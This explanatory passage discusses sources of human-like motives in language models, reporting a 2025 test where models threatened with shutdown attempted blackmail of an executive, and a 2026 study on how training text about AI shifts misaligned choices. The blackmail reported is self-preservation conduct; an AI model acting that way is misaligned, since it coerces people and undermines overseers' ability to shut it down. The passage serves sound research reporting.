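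Language models have another possible source of human-like motives, because they learn from text by people who fear death and want power. In 2025 Anthropic's researchers gave 16 models a fictional company job. The models learned from emails that an executive planned to shut them down and was having an affair. In one version of the test, Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail him in 96 per cent of trials. It may have treated staying in operation as a useful subgoal, or it may have continued the story as a human author would. Murray Shanahan and colleagues had argued in 2023 that a language model is best understood as playing a role. A model playing a role that includes blackmail could do real damage whether or not it wants anything.

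Experiments on training text can help separate these explanations. In early 2026 Cameron Tice and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion weights on different amounts of text about how AI behaves. More stories about harmful AI made the models choose harmful actions more often in test scenarios, while more text about well-behaved AI cut their misalignment score from 45 to 9 per cent. What people write about AI therefore seems to affect how it behaves. These models were small and only answered questions about what they would do, so useful subgoals could still matter more for systems that pursue a goal over a long period.
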